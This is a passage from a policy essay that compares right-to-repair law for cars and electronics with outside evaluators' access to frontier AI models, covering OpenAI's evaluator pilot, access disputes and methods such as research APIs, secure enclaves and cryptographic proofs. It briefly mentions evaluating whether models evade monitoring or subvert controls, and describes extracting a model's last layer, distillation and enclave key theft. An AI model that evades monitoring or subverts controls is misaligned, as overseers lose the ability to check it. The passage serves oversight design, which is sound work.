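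"Non-public information" is a very broad ground for redaction, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. OpenAI accepted some limits on redaction. It can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and both Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the complete Transluce report and can also hear Transluce's complaints.

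Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a stricter term than any in the August investigation. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was an internal one, and METR published a long report about it. If Transluce discovered something similar in December, the committee would find out, but Transluce couldn't tell the public.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other staff. Lama Ahmad, who leads this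 work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both descriptions can be true, since access can be deep in a few places and absent elsewhere. But Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### The disagreement with Apollo

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing the terms of their agreement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's November announcement had promised access to selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers who could explain them.

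Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company had intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while talks were continuing. Nightingale argued in a memo that the access offered was not enough to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to test.

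Without the full contract, it is hard to judge whose reading is better. The word "selected" gives OpenAI wide discretion, and granting access in stages would be normal for a first project. But one of Apollo's four questions is whether models have tried to subvert controls during internal use, and Apollo can't answer that with records from one part of one model's training. If OpenAI widens the access later in the four months, the complaint will matter much less.

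The dispute also shows the value of letting evaluators publicly describe their terms of access. If the pilot had been under a strict confidentiality agreement, the public might have read Apollo's final report without learning how little it covered. The FTC can go to court if Deere breaks a promise in its settlement, whereas Apollo can complain to OpenAI's executives, publish its objection or leave.

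### Equal access without a dealer network

Altman's promise of employee-like access resembles the equal-access rule in repair law, with employees in the place of dealers. But equal access is harder to enforce at an AI developer. Dealers are separate businesses, and a farmer can watch one clear a fault that the farmer's own software can't. Outsiders can't watch an AI developer's staff work, and they can't ask for a tool they don't know exists.

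"Employee" is also a vague standard. A developer employs recruiters and lawyers as well as researchers, and a researcher on one project may have no access to another. The Forum's condition is much better because it refers to the senior staff responsible for comparable risk assessments. Suppose a developer's own team read 50,000 transcripts, queried six checkpoints and ran a probe on the activations to investigate whether a model evades monitoring. An outside team with the same question would be entitled to the same access. If it received 2,000 transcripts and one checkpoint, the shortfall would be obvious.

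If a developer must share the tools it relies on, someone has to record which tools its internal team used. The documents in which the developer argues that a model is safe are a natural place to start, since they have to cite evidence and so would show which tools qualify.

Requiring equal access for outsiders and staff also doesn't guarantee outsiders any access. In August, neither the investigators nor OpenAI's researchers had access to the main model. There were sound security reasons for locking it away, but a developer could use an equal-access rule to avoid scrutiny by never examining a risk itself. Deere can't easily withhold a repair tool from its own dealers without losing repair work. A developer would similarly hurt its own business if it withheld tools that its staff need to build products, but it would lose much less if it neglected tools used only for safety checks. For those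 tools, a duty would have to set a minimum level of access that applies regardless of what staff have.

Some of what employees know isn't in any tool. People inside an AI company share it through Slack and informal conversation, much as Deere's dealers get answers from its help desk. Von Arx told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An evaluator who has every checkpoint but no such conversations may spend weeks finding a fault that many on the training team already know about.

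Employee-like access would be a poor arrangement if it came with an employee's obligations to take instructions and keep the company's secrets. An evaluator's work has little public value without the freedom to choose questions and publish answers. Repair law offers no model for this part of the claim, because a farmer who fixes a tractor doesn't need to publish anything.

### Whether evaluations change what companies do

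There is little public evidence that outside evaluations change company conduct, and much of it concerns documents. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was acceptably low (METR, 2026). METR also wrote an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report as the update anticipated. This suggests that a review can lead a company to correct its reasoning, but not that Anthropic trained or released any model differently.

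In August, the investigators got about four times as many transcripts by complaining about missing data. This changed OpenAI's conduct in the investigation but not its models. A METR report in November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had a wider effect. According to NPR, it raised concern about AI systems that build their own successors, and some people in the field called for new regulation. Private access alone would not have put this pressure on Anthropic, because it came from the report's publication.

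Goodfire's work could have a more direct influence, because OpenAI's researchers can use its findings to change how they train a model. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether they did, but OpenAI's demand for time to fix problems before publication could help. If assessors recorded each fault when they reported it and tested for it again at the end of the delay, their public reports could list which faults the company had fixed.

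## Wireless car data: who controls the channel

Repair laws gave independent garages a port they could use, but carmakers still designed the software behind it. In the late 2010s, some carmakers began installing software that accepts commands only from authorised tools. More repair data also began to travel over mobile networks to the carmakers' own servers, which garages cannot reach through the port. Since 2020, carmakers and the repair trade have fought over who controls this wireless channel, with carmakers mainly citing the risk of hacking. AI developers make a similar objection to outside access, and theirs is stronger because nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model.

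### The gateway and the wireless link

A secure gateway is a small computer between the diagnostic port and the car's internal networks. It generally lets any tool read data but blocks many commands until it verifies that the carmaker has authorised the tool. Fiat Chrysler (FCA, now part of Stellantis) introduced the first one after security researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet in 2015.

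According to *A Landmark Ruling for Right to Repair*, a paper from Opus IVS, which sells diagnostic tools, independent garages could not clear certain fault codes or run two-way tests without authorisation. FCA later let them register, but they had to verify their accounts and pay fees that dealerships did not. Some other carmakers demand proof of professional training, which a small shop may not have.

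The wireless link also made the port less useful to independent garages. A car with telematics can report a failing part while the owner is driving, so the carmaker may offer a dealership appointment before any garage knows about the fault. The 2013 Massachusetts law and the 2014 national memorandum largely left out telematics. According to Opus IVS, some new electric-car makers are starting to omit the traditional port.

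For wireless access, the repair trade favours a design called the secure vehicle interface, in which a garage communicates directly with the car. Many carmakers prefer the extended vehicle, in which the car sends its data to the manufacturer and the garage requests it from the manufacturer's server. Even if the extended vehicle is perfectly secure, it can let the manufacturer see every request, set the price and decide which commands to offer.

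### The Massachusetts law of 2020

In November 2020 Massachusetts voters approved a law that favours the first design. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to Enhance, Update and Protect the 2013 Motor Vehicle Right* covers "mechanical data", meaning any vehicle-specific data related to diagnosis, repair or maintenance, including data sent wirelessly.

From model year 2022, a manufacturer that uses telematics must equip its cars with an open data platform. The owner reaches the platform through a mobile app and can authorise a garage to use it for the length of the repair or another agreed period. The garage can then read the data directly and send commands to the car's components. Each manufacturer must use the same platform for all its makes and models, but platforms may differ between manufacturers.

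A separate clause, aimed at secure gateways, covers the diagnostic port. Access to the port must not require the manufacturer's authorisation, even indirectly, unless the authorisation system is the same for every make sold in the state and a body unaffiliated with any manufacturer runs it.

An owner or garage denied access can sue for $10,000 or three times the loss, whichever is greater. The $10,000 minimum matters because a garage that loses a $300 job is unlikely to sue for $900.

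### The carmakers' suit

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main carmakers' association, sued within weeks. Its *Complaint* warned that access to car data and the systems behind it could "spell disaster" in the wrong hands. The association argued pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides a conflicting state law. A court can find a conflict if nobody could obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs Congress's aims. The association claimed both, citing the federal vehicle-safety and clean-air laws.

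The carmakers' practical argument was that, because the unaffiliated body did not exist, they had no lawful way to keep their access controls. Removing those controls, they said, would make the cars unsafe. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021) also argued after the trial that manufacturers could not comply in the time allowed. This was probably the association's best point, because cars take years to design and the first model year 2022 cars reached showrooms within months of the vote.

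According to Raymond and Shepardson, the state replied that a third party could run the authorisation system. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2021) argued in its post-trial brief that FCA and General Motors could comply safely, and that carmakers' security systems differed too much for one association to sue on behalf of them all.

The state also pointed out that the platform rule applies only to cars with telematics, so a manufacturer could comply by switching telematics off. Subaru and Kia did this on new cars sold in Massachusetts. Their customers lost features such as automatic emergency calls, and garages got no wireless data from those cars.

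### Two letters from the road-safety agency

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, changed its position during the case. *Automotive Right to Repair in Maine*, a collection of documents for legislators by Collamore and Roberts, reprints the agency's two letters.

On 13 June 2023 NHTSA told carmakers that federal law overrode the Massachusetts law. It objected in particular to remote commands, which an attacker might use to interfere with steering, acceleration or braking, perhaps in many cars at once. The agency added that such a weakness would be a safety defect, and that federal law forbids manufacturers to knowingly sell cars with safety defects. But it warned against switching off telematics, because telematics helps emergency services find crashed cars.

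On 22 August the agency wrote to Massachusetts that it had found a way for carmakers to comply safely. With the owner's authorisation, a garage could connect to the car by a short-range link such as Bluetooth. An attacker would then have to be near each car, so a single flaw would be much harder to exploit across thousands of them. NHTSA said federal law would not override this kind of approach if carmakers implemented it properly, and accepted that they might need time to build it. According to Insurance Journal (2023), the state welcomed the clarification.

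In its second letter, NHTSA also narrowed its security objection to the danger of long-range commands, whoever sent them. It wrote that it did not consider independent garages or owners necessarily riskier than manufacturers and dealers. Limiting garages to a short-range link still puts them at a disadvantage, because a carmaker can diagnose a car from 50 miles away.

### The dismissal and the appeal

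The case went to trial in June 2021, and the parties waited almost four years for a decision. A new judge took over in January 2025 and dismissed the case on 11 February. Seyfarth, a law firm, notes that the first public order was a single sentence because the judge had temporarily sealed her reasons.

The judge read the law narrowly and found no clear conflict with federal law, according to Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell*. MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025) quotes her finding that the association had "not met its burden" of proving that the law obstructed Congress's aims. She also found that it lacked standing to sue for all its members. The state therefore won without having to prove that open access was safe. WBUR (2025) reported that the association still expected the decision to create security risks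 for drivers.

The association appealed, and three judges heard the case on 3 February 2026. *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law* (Bigelow, 2026) describes one judge as "troubled" that the law might effectively prevent carmakers from using access controls, since the standard system it requires does not exist. Others questioned whether switching off telematics was a real solution. The judges urged mediation to find a technical answer.

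Massachusetts refused mediation. *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026) quotes the attorney general's view that it would be "unproductive and dilatory". She also pointed out that she had no power to amend the statute, but the parties could have used mediation to design the missing authorisation system. In late August 2026, nearly six years after the vote, they were still waiting for the court's decision.

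### The European ruling

The EU's highest court dealt with secure gateways much more directly in case C-296/22, in which the garage chain ATU and the windscreen repairer Carglass challenged FCA's gateway in Germany. To use all the functions of an ordinary diagnostic tool, a mechanic had to register with FCA, log in through a server FCA had chosen and pay for a subscription. FCA defended this as protection against hackers.

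On 5 October 2023 the Court of Justice ruled against FCA. A 2018 EU regulation entitles independent repairers to a car's diagnostic information, and the court held that a manufacturer can't attach conditions the regulation does not contain. The conditions it named were prior registration and an internet connection to the manufacturer's server.

Under this ruling, legislators can still add a security check, but a manufacturer can't add its own. The EU already has such a check for repairs that might help a car thief, such as programming keys. Under the SERMI scheme, independent inspection bodies approve workshops and their employees, and a separate trust centre issues digital certificates to the people approved.

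### Maine and Congress

Maine's voters approved a similar law in 2023. It calls for an "owner-authorized" platform rather than an "open" one, and it required the state's attorney general to designate an independent body to manage secure access. The attorney general decided to wait for a working group's advice on what that body should do. In January 2025 the carmakers sued in Maine too. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Complaint* argued that nobody could comply with the law because it depended on a body that did not exist.

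The working group included Tesla, the carmakers' association, repair businesses and a privacy organisation. After ten meetings, the group agreed unanimously that the new body should not hold vehicle data or control access to it. Owners and the garages they authorise would get the data directly. Carmakers would remain responsible for security and could at first choose how to provide access. The body would watch for violations, try to settle complaints and refer the rest to the attorney general. The group proposed that the body have 12 members, including three from manufacturers and three from independent garages.

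Legislators then passed a different bill, which Governor Janet Mills vetoed on 7 January 2026. Ratchet+Wrench's *Maine's Right to Repair Working Group Returns to Committee* (2026) reports that she objected to a provision that would have let manufacturers control how others accessed the data. The Auto Care Association (2026) welcomed the veto.

In April Mills signed a law based on the working group's recommendations. It creates a Motor Vehicle Right to Repair Commission to oversee compliance and moves the deadline for carmakers to provide the platform from January 2025 to 1 September 2027. According to Bigelow and Wilson, the carmakers told the federal court in August that they would continue their case with a new complaint.

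The federal REPAIR Act, as introduced in February 2025, went further than either state. It would have given owners and the repairers they chose the same data as dealers, at the same time and cost, including data sent wirelessly. In May 2026 a House committee folded a reduced version into the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act and removed the wireless provisions, so garages would still have no federal right to telematics data. The new bill would turn the industry's existing voluntary agreements into law and let the FTC enforce them. Faegre Drinker calls it the most advanced federal repair proposal so far.

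### What car hacks showed

The 2015 Jeep hack is the best evidence for the carmakers' side. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek got into a Jeep Cherokee's entertainment system over a mobile network, rewrote the software on one of its chips and used that chip to send commands to the rest of the car. They cut the power while a journalist was driving on a motorway, and could disable the brakes at low speed. FCA recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and NHTSA cited that recall in its June letter.

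The hack shows that remote commands can be dangerous, but the researchers got in through a weakness in FCA's own wireless system, without using an independent garage or a repair tool. More recent attacks have also gone through manufacturers' systems. In 2024 Sam Curry and other researchers registered themselves as a dealer on a Kia website. With only a car's number plate, they could then find the car, unlock it and start the engine. Secure Repairs, a group of security professionals who support repair rights, cites weaknesses of this kind in its *Statement on Ruling Upholding Massachusetts Auto Right to Repair Law* and argues that experts agree carmakers could comply with the law safely.

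Attackers can also reach cars through garage equipment. Checkoway and colleagues took over a standard diagnostic device through its wireless connection and could then attack any car a mechanic plugged it into (*Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, 2011). A law that simply removed the gateway would leave cars open to such attacks.

Authenticated access is therefore a reasonable demand, and a neutral party can provide it. Massachusetts has relied on one for years. Carmakers there don't have to release the information needed to reset an anti-theft system directly, but they must release it through the National Automotive Service Task Force, which serves both carmakers and the repair trade and checks who is requesting it. Opus IVS, which wants open access, worries that the Task Force would shut out small shops if it applied such strict checks to ordinary repairs.

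A neutral body would also be an attractive target for hackers, because one breach might expose every make of car. The body could reduce the damage by issuing credentials only with the owner's consent and making each valid for one car and a few hours, so that a stolen credential would not work on other cars.

### Why the objection is stronger for AI

FCA could repair the Jeeps after the hack, but an AI developer has no equivalent fix once its weights are public. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them on a public forum. Weights can also be copied quickly. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 19 minutes.

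Outsiders can learn some of a model's weights without receiving the file. A language model's last layer might turn a list of 2,048 numbers into scores for 100,000 tokens. Those scores can vary in only 2,048 independent directions, so an outsider who collects enough complete sets of them can count the directions and work out the layer's size. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this property to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models, apart from a change of coordinates, for under $20. This was a tiny part of each model, but OpenAI and Google limited their APIs in response.

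A rival can also train its own model on another model's outputs, a method called distillation. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an open-weight model on 1,000 questions with written reasoning from a Google model, and greatly improved its results in competition mathematics. An auditor who keeps copies of a thousand transcripts of raw reasoning therefore has something commercially valuable.

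These dangers come from what an evaluator can take away, so the most useful safeguards limit that and otherwise leave the evaluator as free as possible to investigate. NHTSA's second letter similarly limited the range of the connection without excluding anyone.

### Looking without taking

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager interviewed AI researchers and reviewed published safety studies to find out what access researchers need. Those needs varied greatly by field, and a lack of access often held the research back. They recommended giving each researcher the minimum access their project requires, through an API built for research.

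Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) added that evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as their test questions. In their position paper, they argue that good outside evaluation needs mutual privacy, which means hiding the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer.

| Method | What it protects | What it costs | Use on a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site room | Weights and records, which stay in the building | Travel and supervision. The developer can usually see the tests | Yes. OpenAI opened records to visitors in 2026 |
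| Research API | Weights, except for what the returned values reveal | Software, computing time and limits on queries | In part. Outsiders have had token probabilities and fine-tuning, but no leading developer has publicly offered activations |
| Secure enclave | Weights and test questions | Special hardware, and trust in the chip maker | No public case. An early trial used a small, old model |
| Cryptographic proof | Weights and, in some designs, training data | Very heavy computation, and a question fixed in advance | No public case |

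An on-site room is the simplest method, and it protects the developer well but gives the evaluator hardly any protection. Patent courts already use something similar for source code. Under the model order of the federal court in Northern California, the other side's experts can read code on a secured computer with no network connection, but they can't copy it onto other devices. A large model needs a cluster of processors, so evaluators in such a room would have to work through the developer's own system.

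With a research API, the evaluator works remotely by sending requests to the developer's servers. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US academic project, offers this kind of access to open-weight models. A researcher writes a short program that reads or changes activations, and the project's servers run it inside the model and return the results. The project has hosted the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, so engineers know how to build such a service for a very large model.

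If one layer produces 8,000 numbers of two bytes each, returning its raw activations would send out 16,000 bytes for every token, compared with about four bytes of text. A developer could instead run the evaluator's probe on its own servers and return only the score. The evaluator could not then search the raw numbers for anything unexpected, so the developer might also return a limited quantity of them.

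A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that keeps its contents encrypted while it works. The developer and the evaluator first agree on the program that will run the test. The chip then signs a fingerprint of the program it has loaded. Both check the fingerprint before the developer releases the key to the weights and the evaluator releases the questions. The enclave outputs only the agreed results. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that this protection slowed typical language-model queries on Nvidia processors by less than 7 per cent.

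OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried the method with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using GPT-2 as a stand-in for a secret model. GPT-2, from 2019, fits on a single processor, while a frontier model needs many processors that can verify one another.

This setup is vulnerable to anyone with physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from enclaves on current server chips. Someone with those keys could forge the fingerprint. If the developer hosts the machine, the evaluator has to trust it not to do this. If the evaluator hosts it, the developer has to trust the evaluator not to extract its weights. A third party's data centre would suit both better.

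Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to trust hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the answer came from running the committed weights on the evaluator's question. This would prevent the trick that Goyal and colleagues studied, in which a developer answers a different question from the one the auditor asked.

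The proofs are slow to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports taking up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving 3,000 runs would take about a month. But the auditor could request proofs for a random sample after the developer had committed to all its answers. If the developer had swapped 5 per cent of them, 60 proofs, taking 15 hours in total, would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one swap.

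Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), extended proofs to training. The developer can prove that a model was trained on a particular data set and then answer questions about that data, such as whether it includes a copyrighted work. They demonstrated this on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are much smaller than frontier language models. The method also reveals the model's architecture, which AI companies often keep secret. An auditor can't use it to explore, because each question must be defined exactly before the developer can prove the answer.

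For most audits, a research API with server-side probes looks like the best use of money today, while on-site work suits investigations that need records and conversations. Enclaves are worth testing on a real frontier model because they are the only option that offers mutual privacy at a tolerable speed. Proofs are most useful as an occasional check that the developer has not switched the model or its answers.

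### Who should run the channel

Somebody has to store the weights, decide which evaluators get access, and record what happens. The developer is the natural choice for storage because every extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves. Maine's working group similarly decided that its new body should not hold vehicle data.

An independent body could decide which evaluators get access by checking their competence, security and conflicts of interest against published rules. The developer should not make this decision, because it could shut out its critics, just as a carmaker with its own gateway can turn away competing garages. The developer could object to an evaluator on stated security grounds, and the body would rule on the objection within a fixed time. The body should keep its own copy of the access logs so that neither side could later alter the record of what the evaluator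 asked for and received.

Some government institutes already test frontier models and can handle secrets, so one of them could do this work sooner than a new organisation. But governments also buy and use AI, and might be reluctant to admit an evaluator investigating a system they relied on. A body with members from several sides would be more independent but probably slower. In either case, developers should not have a majority, and their payments should not depend on whom the body admits.

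Massachusetts and Maine both made access to car data depend on a neutral body that did not yet exist, and carmakers used its absence as an argument in court. An AI law should also avoid this gap. It could create the body before the duty to give access begins, or name a regulator to admit evaluators until the body is ready.

The body could also vary its checks with the method of access. If an evaluator misuses a research API, the body can cancel the account, and the weights will not have left the developer's servers. It could therefore give university researchers API access with fairly light checks and reserve its strictest checks for anyone who needs a copy of the weights.

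## Electronics repair laws: exemptions, trade secrets and parts pairing

An access law gives outsiders little if its definitions and exemptions exclude most of what they need, even when a neutral body runs the channel. New York's Digital Fair Repair Act, the first state law to cover electronics in general, is a good example because anyone can compare the bill legislators passed in June 2022 with the version that took effect. Since 2014, manufacturers had kept more than 100 repair bills in 40 states from coming to a vote, according to SecuRepairs' *Gov. Hochul Got It Wrong on Cybersecurity And Repair*.

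### How New York's law shrank

The sponsors had already exempted cars, medical devices, home appliances and farm equipment to get the bill passed. Patricia Fahy, who sponsored it in the Assembly, told Grist that small electronics would give consumers "the biggest bang for their buck". The bill then passed by 145 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 59 to 4 in the Senate.

That summer Apple, IBM and TechNet, a trade association whose members include Apple, Google, Samsung and HP, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. When she didn't immediately veto it, TechNet sent her an edited version. Grist obtained the drafts and emails from repair campaigners, and found many of TechNet's edits word for word in the version Hochul signed in December. She signed the formal amendment in March 2023, according to SDM's *First-in-the-Nation NY Right to Repair Law Exempts Security Devices and Alarm Systems*. The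 table compares the New York State Senate's *Digital Fair Repair Act* (2021), as passed, with its amending bill, *NY S01320* (2023).

| Subject | As passed in June 2022 | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Anything worth over $10 that depends on digital electronics | Hardware first made and sold from July 2023, except products sold only under business or government contracts |
| Manufacturers that do no repairs | No express exemption | Exempt, because the law covers only products for which the manufacturer already provides repair materials |
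| Price of parts | The best terms that any authorised repairer gets | "Reasonable" costs and terms |
| Security locks | Manufacturer supplies passwords and the means to reset locks | No such duty |
| Tools | Must work without an internet connection | May need a connection, and need only work with the manufacturer's own parts |
| Form of parts | No special rule | Manufacturer may supply a pre-assembled unit where a single part is a safety risk, and may withhold some circuit boards |

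According to Engadget's *New York's governor signs watered-down right-to-repair bill*, Hochul wrote that the original bill had "technical issues that could put safety and security at risk". Dailey (2023), in *Weighing the Risks of Right to Repair for Consumer Tech Products*, praised the decision to drop the duty to supply tools for bypassing locks, because phones hold a lot of personal data that those tools would expose. But the original bill let manufacturers release such tools through secure systems, and the amendment also added a clause saying that nobody has to override an owner's anti-theft lock without the owner's permission. Deleting the whole duty therefore went further than the danger required. A member of the FTC's staff, who reviewed TechNet's edits for Fahy's office, warned that it could leave a "hollow right to repair".

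The rule on pre-assembled units is easier to defend, since a punctured lithium battery can catch fire. But the FTC's staff thought manufacturers could easily abuse the rule by selling batteries individually to authorised repairers and only as part of a pre-assembled unit to everyone else.

The current law, the New York State Senate's *Sale of digital electronic equipment; diagnostic and repair information* (2023), gives owners of newer phones, laptops and cameras free manuals and software tools and lets them buy parts on reasonable terms. A manufacturer can't make a repair shop complete its training first. But Todd Bone, whose company repairs data-centre equipment, told Grist that the law offered his business "nothing".

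### Eight later laws

Other states closed some of these gaps. The table draws mainly on Faegre Drinker, with dates from Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Right to Repair Landscape in 2026* (2026) and Grist's *The right to repair is now law in 3 states*.

| State | Main products | In force | Enforcement and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Consumer electronics and appliances priced from $50 | July 2024 | Attorney general and local prosecutors. $1,000 a day, rising to $5,000 |
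| Minnesota | Most hardware with digital electronics, including business computers | July 2024 | Attorney general. Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Oregon | Consumer electronics | January 2025 | Attorney general. $1,000 a day from July 2027 |
| Colorado | Digital electronics, with separate laws for farm equipment and wheelchairs | January 2026 | Private claims for repair, costs or damages. No civil penalty |
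| Washington | Digital electronics, with a separate law for wheelchairs | January 2026 | Attorney general |
| Connecticut | Electronics and major home appliances | July 2026 | Attorney general |
| Texas | Digital electronics | September 2026 | Attorney general, after 30 days' notice to correct the violation |
| Kansas | Digital electronics with a wholesale price above $50 | July 2027 | Attorney general. Court orders only |

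California's penalties are much larger than New York's. A manufacturer that withholds a manual for 30 days risks a $30,000 penalty in California. New York's maximum is $500 per violation, so the attorney general would have to prove 60 violations to reach the same sum. California also requires manufacturers to keep supplying parts for seven years after they stop making a product that costs $100 or more.

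Texas and Kansas let a manufacturer offer a refund or a replacement instead of repair materials. This may satisfy the owner, but the repair shop still has no manual. An auditor would gain nothing from a refund, so an AI law should not include this option.

Attorneys general often rely on complaints, but most people don't know whether a repair law protects them. In June 2025 Consumer Reports' *Do You Have the Right to Repair?* surveyed 2,016 American adults and found that 76 per cent were unsure whether their state had a repair law. Even in the five states that had a digital repair law at the time, 71 per cent were unsure.

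### What manufacturers actually supply

The best evidence on compliance comes from U.S. PIRG Education Fund, which campaigns for repair laws. For its first survey, *Leaders and Laggards in New York*, Sherwood and Proctor (2024) chose 21 products covered by New York's law. They looked for manuals and parts online, then asked customer service for anything they could not find. Each product could earn ten points for its manual and ten for its parts.

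Of the 21 products, nine got an A or a B, three got a C, three got a D and six failed. All four phones got an A or A-minus, while none of the four cameras did better than a D-plus. Only 12 products had instructions for replacing a part.

A bad grade doesn't prove that a manufacturer broke the law. Meta's customer service said the company was not offering repairs for its Quest 3 headset. If so, New York's definition probably exempted Meta. Sony said it gave repair manuals only to accredited centres and certified technicians. This looks much more like a violation, because Sony's answer implies that the manuals exist.

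In its second survey, PIRG gave 40 per cent of 25 products a D or an F (Mass Insider, 2025). The third covered 58 blenders, coffee makers and vacuum cleaners. iFixit's *Small Appliances Are Flunking Right to Repair, PIRG Report Finds* reports that nearly two-thirds failed and only three had a repair manual. Because the surveys covered different products, they don't show whether compliance is improving. Manufacturers offered no repair service for 62 per cent of the small appliances, so an equal-access rule alone would do little for their owners.

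The first survey also left software and diagnostic tools out of its scores because they varied too much between products. Apple's iPhone 15 got full marks for its manual and parts, but a shop with both may still be unable to finish a repair.

### Parts pairing on a phone

Suppose a repair shop replaces a phone's cracked screen with a fully working one from another phone of the same model. The new screen contains a chip with its own serial number, but the phone's main board stores the number of the original screen. When the phone starts, its software compares the two and finds a mismatch. Depending on the model, the phone may display a warning, turn off automatic brightness or stop recognising the owner's face. To fix this, somebody has to register the new screen using the manufacturer's software.

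When Apple launched the iPhone 13 in 2021, an independent screen replacement disabled face recognition unless the repairer moved a tiny chip from the old screen to the new one. After complaints, Apple removed the restriction with a software update, which showed that the phone could work without it. Parts pairing extends well beyond phones. Gay Gordon-Byrne of the Repair Association told EFF that a friend bought a new refrigerator thermostat from GE, and that it would not work until a GE technician entered a password.

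Manufacturers argue that pairing discourages thieves from stealing phones for parts, and that a tampered sensor could let a stranger unlock a phone. Washington's law largely accepts the second argument. It lets manufacturers pair stand-alone biometric components, such as a fingerprint reader, unless they come bundled with a commonly replaced part. Otherwise, it forbids manufacturers to use pairing to do any of these things:

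- prevent someone from installing a working replacement part;
- make the product work less well;
- display misleading alerts about unidentified parts that the user can't immediately dismiss.

Oregon passed the first such ban, in 2024, in similar terms. Morgan Lewis lists Colorado as a third state with a ban, but Faegre Drinker mentions only Oregon and Washington.

If an access duty followed New York's amended rule on tools, an AI developer could comply by offering a research API that runs only tests and probes the developer has approved. An evaluator with an account could investigate only what the developer had anticipated. A rule modelled on Washington's would forbid the developer to block or slow an evaluator's software merely because it came from someone else. The rule could include a narrow exception for genuine security checks.

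### Europe's duty to repair

The European Union's 2024 repair directive, which has applied since 31 July 2026, requires manufacturers themselves to repair certain products, including phones, tablets, washing machines and refrigerators, when a consumer asks. The duty continues after the seller's legal guarantee expires, and the manufacturer may charge a reasonable price. Unlike in New York, a company therefore can't avoid its obligations by having no repair service.

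The directive also prohibits contract terms, hardware and software that impede repair, unless the manufacturer can justify them with "legitimate and objective factors". These include protecting intellectual property, so courts may have to decide how much parts pairing remains legal.

A similar duty could help the users of a faulty AI model, but it would be no use to an auditor.

### The manufacturers' reasons

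In *Nixing the Fix*, its 2021 report to Congress, the FTC found "scant evidence" to support the reasons manufacturers give for withholding repair materials.

The FTC asked for evidence about safety risks such as battery fires. *Why Texas Needs a Right to Repair Law* (Whiting and Gee, 2024) recounts that manufacturers' associations told the FTC that authorised repairers reduce the risk. The FTC found no factual support for the claim that independent shops take less care.

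The National Association of Manufacturers argued that an independent repairer might accidentally disable a security feature or stop a device from installing updates. The FTC accepted that access to some embedded software could create new risks. But it found no empirical evidence that independent shops were more likely than authorised ones to misuse customers' data.

Manufacturers also said that their own repair networks did better work and that customers would blame the brand for someone else's bad repair. The FTC was not convinced that the networks did better work, and manufacturers gave it no empirical evidence of harm to their reputations. It took their arguments about intellectual property rights more seriously, but concluded that in many cases these rights were not an insurmountable obstacle to repair.

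TechNet stood by its position after New York's law was signed. Chris Gilrein, its executive director for the Northeast, told Grist that the original bill had "presented unacceptable risks to consumer data privacy and safety". He called even the final version a "state-mandated transfer of intellectual property" and said consumers had more repair options than ever.

Manufacturers gave the FTC little evidence that independent repair is dangerous, even though they handle returned and damaged devices and had every reason to submit their worst cases. That weakens their case, but the FTC's findings don't prove that independent repair is safe, since nobody systematically records which battery fires follow a repair. AI developers have a stronger security argument, but a legislature could still ask them for evidence about each kind of access they want to refuse.

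### When a repair needs a trade secret

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Owners don't have to register trade secrets, so a manufacturer can call a circuit diagram a trade secret and leave others to challenge the claim.

New York's law doesn't require a manufacturer to reveal any trade secret, and it neither defines the term nor makes an exception for repairs. The legislature had already included this protection in the bill it passed, so it didn't result from TechNet's lobbying. The amendment added that manufacturers don't have to license intellectual property either. Owners can't sue under the law, so they would have to persuade the attorney general to dispute a manufacturer's claim that something is a trade secret. Kansas protects trade secrets and source code.

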